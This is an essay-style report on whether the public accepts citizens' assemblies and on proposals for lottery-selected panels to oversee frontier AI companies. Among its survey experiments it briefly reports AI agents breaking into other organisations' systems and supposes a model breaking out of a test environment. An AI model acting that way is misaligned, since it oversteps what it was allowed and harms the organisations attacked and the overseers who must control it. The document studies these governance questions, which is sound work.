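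## Whether the wider public accepts the result

A verdict by 30 or 100 people can affect millions who did not hear the evidence and cannot vote the jurors out. Philosophers ask whether those people have good reason to accept the verdict, while survey researchers study whether they do and what makes them more or less willing.

### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont objects that binding verdicts demand blind deference. She argues that we can sensibly let other people decide for us only if we know that they broadly share our aims, or if we have some other reason to trust their judgement. Voters who back a party know roughly what it stands for, whereas people outside a citizens' assembly know only that its members resemble the population.

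An assembly may match the public's opinions only until its members start to learn. Suppose 60 per cent of a country opposes driverless lorries, and so do 60 of an assembly's 100 members. After four weekends, 55 members support them. An opponent outside the assembly now knows that at least 15 members who began on her side have changed their minds. If they learned that the lorries crash less often than they had thought, the same information might have changed her mind too. If they care less than she does about drivers' jobs, she has no reason to follow them. She cannot tell from the vote which it was, so she would have to accept the result blindly. Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, quote a prediction that many outsiders will find that the majority of the panel "is not like them".

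The objection applies only when the panel has the last word, and Lafont does not object to advisory panels that prompt public debate. The political theorist Simone Chambers takes a similar view. According to Elstub and Khoban, she considers a panel fully democratic only to the extent that it can convince the public that its choices are worth pursuing.

This objection is also weaker against Bagg's oversight juries. Because the law would set the standard, outsiders could accept a verdict without sharing the jurors' values, as long as they believed the jurors had judged the facts honestly. People accept criminal verdicts on a similar basis.

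### Two replies

In her lecture *From citizen-consumers to citizen-legislators* (2025), Hélène Landemore defends giving panels real power. She argues that elected politicians are too alike in how they live and think, while a panel drawn by lot "looks, feels, and thinks like the larger public". Members serve briefly and are then replaced, so ordinary people rule "not all at once but in turn". Everyone is eligible, and wealth and connections do not improve anyone's chance of being chosen.

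Whether people take turns depends on how many places there are for the population. Athens had about 30,000 male citizens, by Landemore's figure, and its Council of 500 offered 15,000 places over 30 years, or one for every two citizens. In a country of 50 million adults, a national assembly of 150 people, replaced four times a year, would offer 18,000 places over the same period, or one for every 2,800 adults. Each adult would have an equal chance of serving if everyone accepted the invitation, which few people do, but that chance would be very small.

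Landemore could answer that a single vote almost never decides a national election either. But a voter can at least pick a candidate who shares her aims, which gives her the kind of reason for trust that Lafont asks for. An equal chance of selection means that the lottery treated people who weren't chosen fairly, but it gives them no reason to think the assembly decided well. Landemore acknowledges the worry about accountability and suggests that existing democracies combine elections with assemblies drawn by lot.

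The other reply is that the panel should only advise. Political theorists such as Mark Warren and John Gastil argue that panel members make unusually trustworthy advisers, because they have studied the question and don't answer to a party. Outsiders could treat their advice like that of a friend who has read up on a subject. Lafont would object that we know our friends' values but not the panel members'. But if the panel publishes its reasons and its dissent, and voters make the decision, nobody has to defer to the panel. British Columbia left the decision to voters, and the new voting system its citizens' assembly proposed failed in a referendum.

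This is the better answer to Lafont, though it exposes voters to the advertising that a lottery was supposed to avoid. It also works only if voters have heard of the panel. In surveys by Goldberg and colleagues in 2021 and 2022, 40 per cent of respondents in Ireland, 45 per cent in Finland and about half in the United States had never heard of any such body.

### Whether losers accept the decision

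People who get what they want tend to accept any procedure, so the best test is whether the losers accept it. In *Scaling Up*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) ran such a test online with 1,309 Irish citizens in December 2020 and January 2021. Participants said whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, then read an invented story in which the decision went against them. The stories varied in whether a citizens' assembly had first made a recommendation and whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision.

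Involving an assembly raised ratings of the procedure's fairness by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and willingness to accept the decision by 0.4. These gains equal 27 and 14 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. They came mainly from people with little trust in politicians. A referendum raised the two ratings more, by about 1.5 and 1.1 points. People on the losing side therefore valued a vote by everyone more than an assembly's advice, as Lafont would expect.

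A second, preregistered experiment in Ireland tested what happens when a panel does not match the population. In late 2022, 1,308 residents read about the same proposal, and the decision again went against them. When the story described an assembly that closely mirrored the population, ratings of fairness and acceptance were each 0.17 higher than when parliament decided alone, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is about 60 per cent of a standard deviation.

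Small imbalances cut this gain sharply. When graduates had five percentage points too many seats, fairness rose by only 0.09 and acceptance by 0.05. When people who disagreed with the respondent had five points too many, fairness rose by 0.08. The gain disappeared when that surplus reached 20 points, while a 20-point surplus of graduates reduced it less.

Five points is a demanding standard, because it amounts to only two people on a panel of 40. If opinion is split about evenly, a purely random draw will differ from that split by at least two people roughly 63 per cent of the time. Quotas on opinion would prevent this, but organisers rarely set them.

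### The Luxembourg climate assembly

A third experiment used a real assembly. In 2022 Luxembourg's government asked 60 people, with 40 substitutes, to suggest new climate measures. While they were meeting, 2,250 residents answered a survey. Most read one true fact about the assembly's make-up, and a control group read none. All were asked how likely they were to accept its recommendations.

| What respondents read about | Assembly | Population |
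|---|---|---|
| Master's degree | 40% | 30% |
| Upper secondary education at most | 36% | 46% |
| Luxembourg citizenship only | 53% | 53% |
| Very interested in politics | 43% | 24% |
| Satisfied with the government | 80% | 60% |

A sixth group read that 77 per cent of members put the environment ahead of jobs, about 26 percentage points more than among the public. None of the six facts significantly changed average acceptance, which was 6.2 out of 10 in the control group and at most 6.3 in the others.

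Learning about the assembly's makeup did change acceptance in some subgroups. Among people who had been sceptical or undecided about the assembly, acceptance rose from 5.9 to 6.4 when they learned that it matched the population on nationality. Among those who had been favourable, acceptance fell when they learned that it had too few less-educated members, too many government supporters or too many environmentalists. Four of the 12 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. There is probably a real effect, but any one of the four results could be due to chance.

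The Irish and Luxembourg results conflict less than they seem to. The Irish respondents knew they had lost, and some had just read that their opponents held too many seats, so they could blame the loss on the panel's make-up. The Luxembourgers were judging an assembly that had not yet recommended anything. People may care about a panel's make-up mainly once they dislike its verdict.

The figure on satisfaction with the government matters most for capture, because the government convened the assembly and would receive its report. Yet respondents who were told that government supporters were overrepresented by 20 points were, on average, about as willing to accept the assembly's advice as those who were told nothing.

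### When the government ignores the panel

Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire*, studied how the public reacts when a government ignores or cherry-picks a panel's advice. In mid-2020 they surveyed 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Participants read an invented newspaper article about how the Flemish government had spent €10 million on transport. In some versions, the government had first asked 50 randomly selected citizens, who recommended two measures.

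The table shows how a panel changed people's ratings, compared with a decision by politicians alone. The Irish figures come from Germann and colleagues' experiment.

| What happened to the advice | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Flanders (scale 1–7): followed in full | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| Flanders: ignored | −0.64 | −0.53 |
| Ireland (scale 0–10): followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Ireland: overturned | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |

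In Flanders, ignoring a panel was worse than never asking one, and it lowered trust in the government by about a quarter of a point. Adopting only one of the two measures also seemed to lower ratings, by 0.15 to 0.32 points, although Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory.

The Irish respondents were more forgiving than the Flemish when a panel's advice was overturned, and it made no clear difference whether politicians or voters had overturned it. In the Irish scenario, an overturned panel had taken the respondent's side, so respondents may have been pleased that it agreed with them. They also lived in a country where governments had already dropped many such recommendations. The Flemish sample had too many older, male, highly educated and politically interested people, who may be quicker to notice when a panel is overruled. Nobody has tested which of these explains the difference.

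Both experiments found that a panel increases trust most when the government adopts all of the panel's recommendations. This rewards conveners who keep their promises, but also those who set a narrow remit. A ministry that asks a panel only how to introduce a technology, not whether to, can probably adopt every recommendation and get the full gain in trust.

### What people say they want from a panel

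Goldberg and colleagues asked 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland to choose between imaginary panels in five pairs. Features such as size and powers varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each feature changed a panel's chance of being picked.

Respondents were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose panels with binding powers than panels that advised officials. This difference is modest, though Goldberg and colleagues describe the public as very reluctant to give panels real power. They add that this reluctance does not amount to a general rejection. People who trusted other citizens to make political decisions were more open to binding verdicts. Respondents also preferred random selection to volunteers, 500 members to 20, and a 71 per cent majority to a 52 per cent one.

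The largest effect they highlight is that panels on which citizens sat with politicians, civil servants and interest groups were 5.7 points more likely to win than panels of citizens alone. This is awkward for anyone worried about capture, because many people apparently find a panel more reassuring when it includes some of the people the lottery was meant to keep out.

People who said they had taken part in such a panel were also more open to binding powers, but this is weak evidence because many of them were probably thinking of ordinary public meetings. About 4 per cent of respondents said they had taken part. In the United States that would be some ten million adults, far more than all the known bodies in the world could have seated.

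After a 2020 survey of more than 15,000 adults in 15 Western European countries, researchers concluded that the public did not know enough about the benefits of citizens' assemblies, according to King's College London's *Study finds Europeans are not ready for citizens assemblies*. People Powered's *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* reports that people who felt politically incompetent or disliked elites were more supportive, but that support often depended on expecting a result they would like. Such support may not last if people dislike the verdict.

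Nearly all the evidence comes from Western democracies. Paulis has begun to broaden it by comparing six European and four Asian countries.

### What invented stories cannot show

Participants in these experiments accept or reject decisions that will not affect them. Someone who rates an imaginary basic income 7 out of 10, for example, will not have to pay the tax for it. The researchers also measured reactions within minutes of a single reading, while real opponents have months to attack a panel's members, funding and witnesses.

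People who read the stories also learn what the panel did and, in the second Irish experiment, exactly how far its make-up departed from the population's. Few people know this about a real panel. By the time of the Luxembourg experiment, about 70 per cent of respondents had heard of their country's assembly, but on average they answered only one of three factual questions about it correctly. A panel's imbalances cannot reduce the trust of people who never learn about them.

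Ireland's abortion referendum suggests that voters can still accept a panel's recommendation after a scandal. They approved the change to the abortion clause by a wide margin months after news broke that a recruiter had found members of the citizens' assembly through friends and family. But they were voting on abortion, not on the assembly, and many had made up their minds long before.

The experiments also did not test most of what determines a panel's independence, including who wrote the question, who paid the organiser and who chose the witnesses. They varied the panel's make-up, powers and follow-up and, in one case, whether a government or an outside group had started it.

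### Trusted and trustworthy

A panel can be trusted without being trustworthy, because people may accept its verdicts even if it was captured. The experiments suggest that people respond to features such as random selection, resemblance to the population, a clear majority and full adoption of the advice. A convener who has already decided the outcome can arrange all of these. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that outsiders support a panel and its results when they see its members as "people like them", but such a panel may still have heard only the company's witnesses.

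Critics have long expected governments to exploit such panels to win public acceptance. The political theorist Carole Pateman, whom Elstub and Khoban quote, warned that panels could become "useful legitimating devices for an already decided policy". *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* makes a deeper objection, that a panel's usefulness to the authorities can undermine legitimacy, because legitimacy requires citizens themselves to demand that the authorities justify what they do. Even Landemore thinks "participation-washing", in which panels prop up the existing system, is more likely than real reform.

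People can see a decision as more legitimate without knowing any more about whether the result is accurate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, without a citizens' panel, in which 181 people voted on proposals such as a $30 minimum wage. Some could first explore a display of other people's views, with recordings of the personal experiences behind them. Everyone then read that the decision had gone against them. The announced results could not all have been genuine, since not everyone can be in the minority. Yet people who had used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate than those who had not. Hearing other people's experiences is valuable, and the display may deserve some of this trust, but it gave users no information about whether the votes had been counted honestly.

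### What an outsider can check

The most useful signs that a panel is honest are those a captured panel would find hard to fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one panel in five is captured. Ninety per cent of honest panels match the population on age, sex and region, but so do 85 per cent of captured ones, because their organisers use the same quotas. A match should therefore lower an outsider's estimate of the chance of capture only from 20 to 19 per cent. Now suppose that 70 per cent of honest panels publish every draft of their question, but only 10 per cent of captured ones do. Publishing the drafts should lower the estimate from 20 to about 3 per cent, and refusing to publish them should raise it to about 43 per cent.

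An outsider would learn most from these:

- The number of invitations and volunteers, and how the volunteers and the final panel compare with the public in their opinions of the issue and of the convener. DemocracySpot's *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations* (2023) complains that debates about such bodies have given little attention to the criteria for calling one representative.
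- Every draft of the question, with the options that somebody removed and the reasons.
- The organiser's contract, especially any right of the convener to withhold payment or change the report.
- The witnesses whom the organiser considered and rejected, and the log of changes to the briefing.
- The instructions to facilitators, or to any software that drafted text, along with all the votes and dissenting statements.
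- A signed statement on the fairness of the process from advocates on each side, written before the verdict. Afterwards, the losers have a reason to complain and the winners a reason not to.
- The convener's record over several panels, including topics it refused to put to one and verdicts it disliked.

Few members of the public will read the records of a citizens' jury, so in practice journalists, academics and campaigners on the losing side do the checking. They need the original records, because the organiser could slant a summary as easily as a briefing paper.

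In the second Irish experiment, a panel known to over-represent graduates by five percentage points earned only about half the usual gain in perceived fairness. An organiser who did not disclose the same imbalance would have kept the whole gain. If disclosure is voluntary, organisers who report such imbalances will therefore be trusted less than those who hide them. To prevent this, the same disclosure rules would have to apply to every panel and take effect before the first invitation goes out.

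## What is proposed for frontier AI

Outsiders can at least ask to see a citizens' jury's contracts, drafts and votes, but they can see much less of what happens inside the companies that build frontier AI. In late 2026 the main outside check on those companies is a few evaluators the companies have let in. Several writers and campaigners want people chosen by lottery to provide a check that the companies do not control.

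### Evaluators whom the companies let in

METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to measure how much the company's own AI was speeding up its research. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

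According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

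Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Both reasons may be genuine, but they cover much of the same material, so outsiders can't tell whether safety or business explains a particular redaction.

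METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR was therefore willing to contradict its host. But Anthropic had written the threshold, and checking a company against its own rule does not establish whether the rule is strict enough.

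Anthropic has since offered better terms. In October it gave six METR staff laptops, office space and access broadly similar to that of its own risk team, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish the results of this separate work without approval. Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can publicly dispute a removal. So far METR is the only evaluator with these terms. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

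Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for independence, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners have a legal right of entry, while the evaluator METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

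Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. She adds that companies make few claims precise enough for an outsider to verify. Evaluators therefore often give expert opinions, and it is hard to build safety standards on opinions whose basis nobody else can examine. A citizens' panel would have the same problem if it had to accept such opinions without seeing the basis for them.

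### A witness that rivals could believe

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and the heads of rival labs agreed almost at once. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, explain that this agreement is not enough because each lab fears that the others will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. Audrey Tang was the first head of the Taiwanese digital ministry that held the 2024 discussion on online fraud.

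They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will leave too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab gains 10 if it and its rival both slow down, nothing if it slows down alone, and 4 if it races, whatever the rival does. The lab should then expect to do better by slowing down if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that its rival will too. If there are five rivals and all of them have to slow down, it must be about 83 per cent sure of each one, since 0.83⁵ is about 0.4. If it is 80 per cent sure of each, the chance that all five slow down is only 33 per cent, so it races. At 90 per cent the chance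 is 59 per cent, so it slows down. A modest increase in trust can therefore change the outcome.

This reasoning depends on how much a lead is worth. If racing while the rival held back brought a gain of 12, racing would be best whatever the rival did, and no reassurance would help. This would be a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang think a lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because a lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included", but anyone who thinks the danger is small will disagree.

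To build trust, Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators inside the labs could do the verification, but Landemore and Tang think evaluators who are engaged by the labs and judge against the labs' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government. They propose a global citizens' assembly as the witness. It would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both labs and governments.

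Assembly members could not inspect a training run themselves, so they would depend on the evaluators for facts. They could still judge whether the evaluators had enough access, whether the thresholds were acceptable and whether a lab had kept its commitments. Governments might not trust the members. If 100 seats were shared by population, India would have about 18, China 17 and the United States four. American officials would doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely, and Chinese officials would want to know who was paying for the assembly.

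The idea of a global assembly on AI predates the current alarm. Landemore (2023), with Tang and Andrew Sorota, proposed global deliberation on AI governance. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were already setting up a permanent global assembly, though it would begin with climate change.

### From chatbots to assemblies

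A global assembly would take time to organise, so in August 2026 Landemore proposed starting with something quicker. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI, with separate results for each region where opinions differed. Groups of people would then discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators. Finally, countries would hold local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would accept, amend or replace the text. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the last stage, so that AI companies do not end up owning a process they started.

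The order is meant to ensure that there is at least a draft if dangerous AI arrives soon. But companies would run the only stage that is certain to happen. Landemore acknowledges that the models doing the summarising have values of their own. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries. Many models held more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. She suggests having several models debate the draft and leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control all the models.

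The finished constitution would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners have cited for decades even though no court can enforce it. A country or company that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to supplies of chips.

### A council that chooses model constitutions

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected people from across the United States. Members would train for three months and then serve for two years. The council would choose three constitutions for AI models, similar to the one Anthropic wrote for Claude. The federal government would then use its spending power to promote them, by buying AI only from companies that had adopted one of the three.

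The council would choose among constitutions submitted by AI labs, non-profits, university programmes and members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would analyse the submissions and study how models behaved under each one. It could also call the council back if new AI abilities made a constitution inadequate. Companies could refuse to take part, but Frazier expects few to give up federal contracts to do so, and thinks that private customers would come to prefer the same standard.

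Choosing from finished texts leaves staff fewer opportunities to steer the drafting. But it also makes the list of candidates important, and the companies would write some of the texts on it. A company would need to adopt only one of the three chosen texts, so the most permissive would in effect be the standard. If each member had one vote and the three most popular texts won, 26 votes out of 100 would guarantee a text a place, because four texts cannot each get 26. A company would then need to persuade only about a quarter of the council, and would have two years to do so.

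CAISI would have even more influence than the members. Frazier expects it to help compile and vet the training materials. It would also analyse the candidates and decide when to reopen a choice. A president who opposed strict AI rules could influence all of this work by appointing CAISI's leaders.

The plan also relies on models doing what their constitutions require. Frazier thought in June that they mostly did. But by October, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). A constitution also covers only how a model behaves, not how quickly a company should build the next one.

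### Parallel juries and community assemblies

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine fear that AI able to do most work would let powerful people neglect everyone else, much as oil money lets some rulers ignore their citizens. Starting from this concern, Antoine Vergne proposes government by citizens drawn by lot in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, with several juries working in parallel and panels that can reconvene quickly.

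Parallel juries are a promising protection against capture. Suppose five juries consider the same question and each has a 20 per cent chance of being captured, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are captured is about 6 per cent. But if all five get the same briefing, anyone who slants it captures them all, and the chance is 20 per cent again. So the juries would need different organisers, witnesses and facilitators, which would make them more expensive. Disagreement between the juries would also be a warning that something had gone wrong, or that the question was closer than one jury's vote suggested.

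The Citizens' Track campaign has the more modest aim of giving citizens' recommendations a place in international talks. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies, Field Reid and colleagues (2026) want the leaders of those talks to create "docking points", where officials would have to consider the results of public deliberations around the world. They also want funders to support community assemblies on AI and deliberation across borders.

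The campaign's first target was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries. The campaign launched its white paper around that time and later sent recommendations for the next Dialogue. According to its website, Citizens' Track on AI, it was designing a toolkit for community assemblies in September. The next opportunity is an international AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

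Several of the campaign's supporters organise deliberations themselves, including Missions Publiques, the consultancy that helped to run the European Commission's panel on virtual worlds. These supporters know the work well but would benefit from more of it, so an independent body should choose the organisers of any official assembly.

### Where these plans could be captured

The table applies the test of the five parts, with briefing and facilitation in one column.

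| Proposal | Who convenes | Who takes part | Who briefs or facilitates | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore and Tang's global assembly | A body independent of labs and governments | People who reflect humanity's diversity | Evaluators inside the labs supply the facts | Labs and governments that trust it |
| Landemore's three stages | AI companies, later governments and the UN | Chatbot users, then online groups, then assemblies | AI models at first | Companies and governments, voluntarily |
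| Frazier's council | The US government | 100 Americans chosen at random | Experts from government and industry | Federal buyers |
| Citizens' Track | Community groups, with UN forums receiving the results | Varies between communities | Local organisers with a shared toolkit | UN forums, which would have to consider the results |

Frazier's council has the strongest means of enforcing its decisions, because companies that ignored it would lose contracts, but it depends most on a single government. Landemore and Tang's assembly is the most independent on paper, and for that reason nobody has an obvious duty to pay for it or obey it. A lottery gives less protection as participation becomes more open. Chatbot users who answer a survey choose themselves, so a company with enough enthusiastic users could fill the results with its supporters without breaking any rule.

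Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes five designs for global deliberation. One is an expert group that would pay existing bodies to take up AI questions, such as asking a standing climate assembly about AI's effects on the environment. This would save the time needed to set up a new assembly, but the expert group would choose the questions.

### Sorting the tasks

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) divides AI governance into four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, because these decisions need thought more than speed. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires specialists, quick work and information that may be dangerous to share.

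Deciding how to respond to an emergency falls in between, because officials have to act quickly but the public has a right to limit what they do. Xiyue proposes that an assembly set the limits in advance. For example, it might decide that a regulator may shut down a model for up to 14 days after the model breaks out of a test environment, but must publish its reasons and get a court's approval for anything longer. Officials would not have to consult anyone during the emergency.

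An assembly could then examine whether officials and companies had kept within those limits. Bagg's citizen oversight juries would do something similar for a single decision. This review complements setting values, but different people should probably do each, because members who set a limit and then judged whether it had worked would have a reason to defend it.

The proposals address different tasks among the four. Frazier and Landemore mainly ask citizens about values, while the global witness would mainly review conduct. METR's work at Anthropic is diagnosis, which a body chosen by lottery cannot replace.

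### Speed

Recent technology panels took three to six months to report, not counting most of the preparation. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the earlier rate, six months now produce roughly as much progress as a year did before. At three times the earlier rate, METR's upper figure, six months produce as much as 18 months did.

Even the estimates of this speed keep changing. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* noted that Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7, and METR's measurement, which included unreleased models, was 1.9. A jury briefed on any one of these figures would soon have been out of date, and a jury shown only released models would have been judging systems that Anthropic had already surpassed.

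Defenders reply that assemblies can be much faster than they usually are. *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, Tang's website, describes how the 447 participants in the 2024 discussion met in 44 online rooms, and AI software combined their proposals the same day. This shortens the time needed to meet and write, but preparation was also easier because most people already understood scam advertisements and the government had been working on the subject. A standing panel would also save time, since its members would already have the basic training. But its permanent staff could gain influence over the members, as in Ostbelgien.

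Many questions about frontier AI do not become outdated when a new model appears. Whether a company should be allowed to judge its own safety tests, for example, will be as relevant next year as it is now. Assemblies could write rules based on what a model can do rather than which model it is, as Frazier suggests lawmakers should. Such rules are harder to word, because jurors would be setting limits for abilities that nobody has seen yet.

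### Secret or dangerous information

Some information about AI would help criminals or hostile governments, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access to it. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 6 per cent with six evaluators and 63 per cent with 100 jurors. Jurors may be as honest as evaluators, but they have less practice protecting files and are easier to deceive.

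Xiyue's division of tasks avoids part of this problem, since jurors deciding how much risk to accept do not need to know how to carry out an attack. They might only need to know that a model could help an untrained person carry one out, and how confident the testers were. But someone has to write that summary, and the jurors could not check it.

METR's published assessment is a partial model because it includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. A jury could demand the same list from every company, and ask an evaluator to explain under oath how much its conclusions depended on the evidence it could not discuss. Jurors could also choose three members by lot to read the originals in a secure room and report whether the summary was fair, without revealing details. If each reader posed the same invented 1 per cent risk, the chance of a leak would be about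 3 per cent. The weak point would be security clearance, because officials who could reject readers could remove critics.

These measures would not have given the public the evidence that Anthropic redacted in November. The company objected that the evidence could speed up its competitors. Three jurors repeating METR's conclusion would only have added three more people to trust, but the jurors could have reported whether Anthropic redacted more than it needed to avoid helping competitors.

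### Technical depth

Defenders of lay judgement often cite Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 1976 the city argued over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different species. The city set up a review board of residents that included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research with safeguards much like those that leading scientists had recommended. Biotechnology companies later settled in the city, partly because the rules were clear, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026).

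The case is good evidence that lay people can follow a technical dispute, but the city chose the members itself rather than by lottery. Scientists also argued both sides in public, so residents could hear from people who understood the work. With frontier AI, though, the people who know most about an unreleased model work for its developer. Scientists had also already worked out the safeguards, while Cotra describes a field without settled methods.

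The lack of settled methods is also a reason to involve citizens. METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. When experts cannot agree whether progress has sped up by a factor of 1.3 or three, somebody has to decide whether to slow down before the answer is known. That decision depends on how bad it would be to slow down needlessly compared with continuing when it was wrong to, and experts have no special authority on this. Jurors could say, for example, that a one-in-ten chance of the higher figure would be enough to justify a delay. They would first need an honest account of the uncertainty, which is harder to give than a list of facts.

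### States that refuse

Neither the United States nor China has accepted the case for a joint slowdown. President Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). Amodei himself acknowledged that American labs could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed.

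Trump also told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he believes this, he sees a prisoner's dilemma where Landemore and Tang see a stag hunt, and a trusted witness would not change his mind. He would first have to believe that winning the race could be disastrous. An assembly might help convince him by changing public opinion, but new evidence or another serious incident would probably have more effect.

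The sanctions Landemore proposes face a similar difficulty. Countries that joined could threaten to withhold chips or computing power from those that did not, but American companies supply much of both. Europe has some leverage through ASML, the Dutch maker of machines used to produce advanced chips. A group of smaller countries could also use an assembly's recommendations as a common position in negotiations, which would be useful even if the United States and China did not take part.

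Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries are already working together without a citizens' assembly. They have proposed common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee frontier AI, according to *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former OECD chief of staff. The article points out that governments created the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s. A citizens' panel could advise the proposed AI agency, but the agency would need the power to inspect companies with or without one.

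### The case for experts or elected politicians

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford, sees little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China for now. In Trager (2026), *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, an essay that appeared in Greek, he proposes a new international organisation to set AI standards, modelled on the bodies that govern global finance. It could work on technical rules continuously and protect confidential information. The idea gets some support from a survey cited by Rose, in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the government or industry to deal with AI safeguards.

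Industry has also captured expert bodies more often than any other kind. A jury chosen by lottery that could review the standard-setters' decisions would reduce this risk, though experts would still write the standards.

Elected legislatures can compel companies to produce documents, which neither METR nor an ordinary citizens' jury can do. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic to get METR's full report. Unlike jurors, members of Congress also answer to voters. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate in the November 2026 elections, and AI was among the issues that moved voters. Overriding a presidential veto of a strong AI law would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat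 voted for it, supporters would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

It is fair to ask what a citizens' assembly would add to existing polls. In five national polls that Hendrix compared, between 55 and 77 per cent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll asked a different question. Wiblin reports that four in five want to keep safety rules even if they slow development. Politicians who oppose such rules almost certainly know what the public thinks, so another 100 citizens saying the same thing would probably not change a president's vote.

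In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that a handful of executives and officials are making the most important decisions without political accountability, and that any new arrangement must be representative, transparent and accountable. Polls cannot meet this standard, partly because they seldom ask people to weigh trade-offs. Someone who wants AI to slow down may not have considered whether they would accept a two-year delay to a promising medicine, or higher risks from a foreign rival. An assembly could work through those choices and give legislators a more specific answer than a poll could.

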